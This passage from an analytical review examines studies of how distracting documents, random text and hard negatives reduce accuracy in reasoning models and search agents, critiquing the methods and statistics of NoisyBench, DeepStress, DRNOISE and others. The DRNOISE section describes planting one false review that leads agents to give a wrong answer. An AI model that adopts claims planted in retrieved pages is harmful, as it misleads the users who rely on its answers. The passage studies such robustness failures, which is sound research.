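| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on MuSiQue fell 2.3 points with random documents and 49.9 with hard negatives. Length can't explain the difference, because random chats were the longest additions on average and lowered the score only to 84.9. The scoring was lenient, since Lee and colleagues usually allowed eight attempts and counted a question as solved if any succeeded.

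The paper's abstract mentions a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to the smallest DeepSeek model, whose average over the eleven datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3. It is a relative fall in a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = n / Σᵢ (1 / xᵢ)

Here n is the number of scores and xᵢ is each score. One score near zero can pull the harmonic mean down sharply, and the model's score on a simulated customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the harmonic mean falls by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%.

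Even the MuSiQue results are open to doubt. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 22.2 with hard negatives in the main results, but 46.5 in the same paper's training experiments, before any extra training. On MultihopRAG, its two scores were 28.0 and 61.0. Five models scored between 26 and 33 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives, and among them Gemini-2.5-Pro was only four points above a model with 4 billion parameters. The other two models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored 72.4 and 63.3. Lee and colleagues ran these two through a different service, so the setup may also have differed.

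They also don't state whether the gold documents stayed in the prompt when they added the hard negatives, although one of their printed examples suggests so. If some were missing, the scores would partly reflect the missing evidence. The chains of false steps that Yun and colleagues added to MuSiQue questions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores far less than the hard negatives did.

All seven models date from 2025, so none of these scores describes a current model.

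### Distractors or contradictions

The drops would mean something different if the hard negatives contradicted the correct answer. According to the paper's appendix, Lee and colleagues used the hard negatives already in the document datasets. MuSiQue's hard negatives are paragraphs that support other questions, so they should rarely contradict the correct answer.

SealQA, the third document dataset, is a less clean test of irrelevant documents. One of its questions is who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. The prompt includes a fan's post claiming that Taylor Swift has the most wins, with four, and a passage crediting the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five. The post gives a false answer to the question itself, so it is counterfactual under the definitions used here.

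For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives, with instructions to make each problem harder without changing the correct answer. A language model then checked the results, and Lee and colleagues discarded 2.7% of the examples.

The checks missed some problems. One question from BBQ, a test of social bias, asks which of two parents strictly obeys their husband. The question doesn't indicate which, so the correct option is "Not enough info". According to the model's written reasoning, the added text describes one parent, Noor, listening to her husband and accepting his view, and the model chose her. A careful reader might also choose Noor, because the added text supplies evidence for that option.

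With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ fell from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's fell from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite the drops with hard negatives as evidence that even random text can make a model misaligned.

### Controlled tests with irrelevant text

Researchers have more control with arithmetic problems, because they can check that an added sentence leaves the solution unchanged. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) cites two tests that use such problems. For GSM-IC, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school problems and found that it could substantially lower accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC to control the distracting material more precisely.

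Zhang and colleagues tested added text that contained no plausible answers. They put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before questions from four benchmarks. They sampled 20 answers per question with the strings and 20 without, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

Average accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. Suppose the added words lower a model's success rate on one question from 90% to 40% and raise it on another from 40% to 90%. The average stays at 65%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions where it fell most. Random variation between samples would produce some drop in this group even without the added words, so they estimated that amount and subtracted it. The table shows changes in percentage points.

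| Model | MMLU-Pro, average change | MMLU-Pro, loss in worst tenth | SimpleQA, average change | SimpleQA, loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 10.0 | −0.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 26.2 | +0.4 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 15.9 | −5.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 21.4 | −0.4 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 47.3 | −1.8 | 51.6 |

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A model's answers changed somewhat more on questions where it was already unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether those answers would get better or worse.

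The effect also appeared with random web pages and with earlier questions and answers, and even ten tokens of made-up words caused some of it. In studies that count how many correct answers become wrong after researchers add a distractor, some of those answers might have changed with any added text, and some wrong answers may have become right. This is another reason to compare distractors with neutral text of the same length.

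### Whether longer reasoning causes errors

One NoisyBench question is about the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model identifies the state as Texas and picks out the elevation the documents give for Fort Davis, the correct answer. It then goes through passages about Tennessee, Nevada and Lake Superior, considers Fort Stockton, and answers Austin because Dell has its headquarters there. Austin is the right type of answer and has a link to Dell, but nothing in the documents indicates that it is the highest city.

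Lee and colleagues cite this as an example of overthinking. They grouped questions by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. This comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because the groups contain different questions, and harder questions could both require more reasoning and lead to more mistakes.

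A second comparison avoids this problem by using the same questions in every length group. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the shortest answers with progressively longer ones. Longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue when there were no distractors, but with hard negatives they were less accurate on every benchmark tested.

Confusion could still explain that result, although question difficulty can't. If a model loses track of the evidence on one attempt, it may write more while trying to recover and also be more likely to answer incorrectly. The extra length would then be a symptom of the error, so cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily help.

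To test whether reasoning has a causal effect, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments with made-up words. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced the damage on the worst-affected questions, but raising it from medium to high did not help further. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced the loss in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

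Some reasoning therefore helps against meaningless text. Plausible wrong answers could be different, because a model can use its extra steps to find arguments for one. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with distracting images. Models trained to reason mentioned the distractors more often than their base versions did, particularly in wrong answers. But a model that writes more has more chances to mention a distractor, so this is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the errors.

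Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, which found that long irrelevant contexts made models reason less and lowered their accuracy. Outputs in NoisyBench also became slightly shorter as the distractors got longer. Lower accuracy can therefore come with either longer or shorter reasoning, depending on the text.

### Agents that run their own searches

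Lee and colleagues also gave their reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. These agents beat the plain models when the prompt contained no distractors, but did worse than the plain models when it contained random documents, random chats or hard negatives. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry early mistakes into later steps, but they did not test these explanations separately.

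In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) controlled what an agent's searches returned by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder benchmark for search agents. In one condition, every document came from the evidence for an unrelated question, so an agent had to answer from memory, keep searching or admit that it did not know.

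Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, gave wrong answers to 79.2% of the questions when the documents were irrelevant, compared with 19.5% when they were relevant. The GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano agents instead mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they reached the limit of 100 searches. Rousseau and colleagues think Search-R1's narrow training rewards made it brittle, but its size and other differences from the GPT models could also explain the result.

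To credit this caution, they defined a score that depends on ρ, the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and correct:

- A correct answer earns 1.
- Declining to answer or running out of searches earns 1 − ρ.
- A wrong or badly formatted answer earns 0.

If no document is relevant, ρ is zero and a model gets full credit for declining to answer. Averaged over three tests in which all documents were untrustworthy, irrelevant or false, GPT-5 mini at low effort scored 0.90 and Search-R1 scored 0.37. Their shares of correct answers were much closer, at 41% and 35%.

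False documents on the right subject were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, another open search agent, gave wrong answers to 59.1% of questions when all the documents were false and 33.8% when all were irrelevant. Hard negatives probably fall between these cases, because they are on the right subject but don't assert a false answer. The experiment did not include them. Each search also returned only one document, so the agent never had to choose between several results at once.

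Many correct answers also came from memory. GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly even when every document was false, but accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was close to zero in the same condition.

*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how much more damage a direct false claim can do. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, Brindle Components, but an agent can work it out by combining records. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking review that named Orison Fabrication instead.

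| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with the false page | Previously solved tasks answered with the planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

The false page is counterfactual, so these losses don't measure distraction. The scores without it are more relevant here, because the agents still had to search a large collection of mostly unrelated documents and, in the supplier task, use the records to rule out other suppliers. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved nearly all the tasks under those conditions. It seems to have handled irrelevant documents and rival candidates well until a page asserted that one of those rivals was the answer.

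According to *CORE* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, which deliberately mixes supporting documents with hard negatives. A single score doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and still chose a wrong candidate. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that such a small collection makes it easier for developers to tune a system to the benchmark or for a model to memorize parts of it. *CORE* therefore also tests agents on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and 553 million web documents.

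Agents that keep every search result soon build up very long prompts. Gao and colleagues found that the first few hard distractors cause much of the harm, but their evidence comes mainly from models that answer without extended reasoning. Some newer systems don't keep everything in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a coding agent that can keep notes when its prompt fills up and search the earlier text later. Searching the earlier text could let an agent recheck a doubtful answer against its source, but the notes could also preserve a wrong answer after the passage that suggested it is no longer in the prompt.

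### Results for newer models

Most tests on newer reasoning models show smaller losses than NoisyBench does. In *MUDDLE*, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning at medium effort, lost less than six points when given four related documents. GPT-5 mini's loss is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Current models lost only about 10 points even when given the rival chains of facts that Tao and colleagues wrote.

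LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes tests that hide several similar items, or "needles", in a long conversation and ask for a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million. On a version with only two needles and a million tokens, MiniMax M1 scored 58.6%, the best of the five models LLM Stats lists.

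Every other poem about tapirs is a plausible wrong answer, because it is the right type of item and fits most of the request. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a current model can pick out the right item among similar ones, even in a very long text. But the request states exactly which item to return, and that item is always present. When a model answers a question from retrieved passages, it may have to work out which version of a television show a date refers to. The search may also have missed the right passage, and distractors seem to mislead current models most when that happens.
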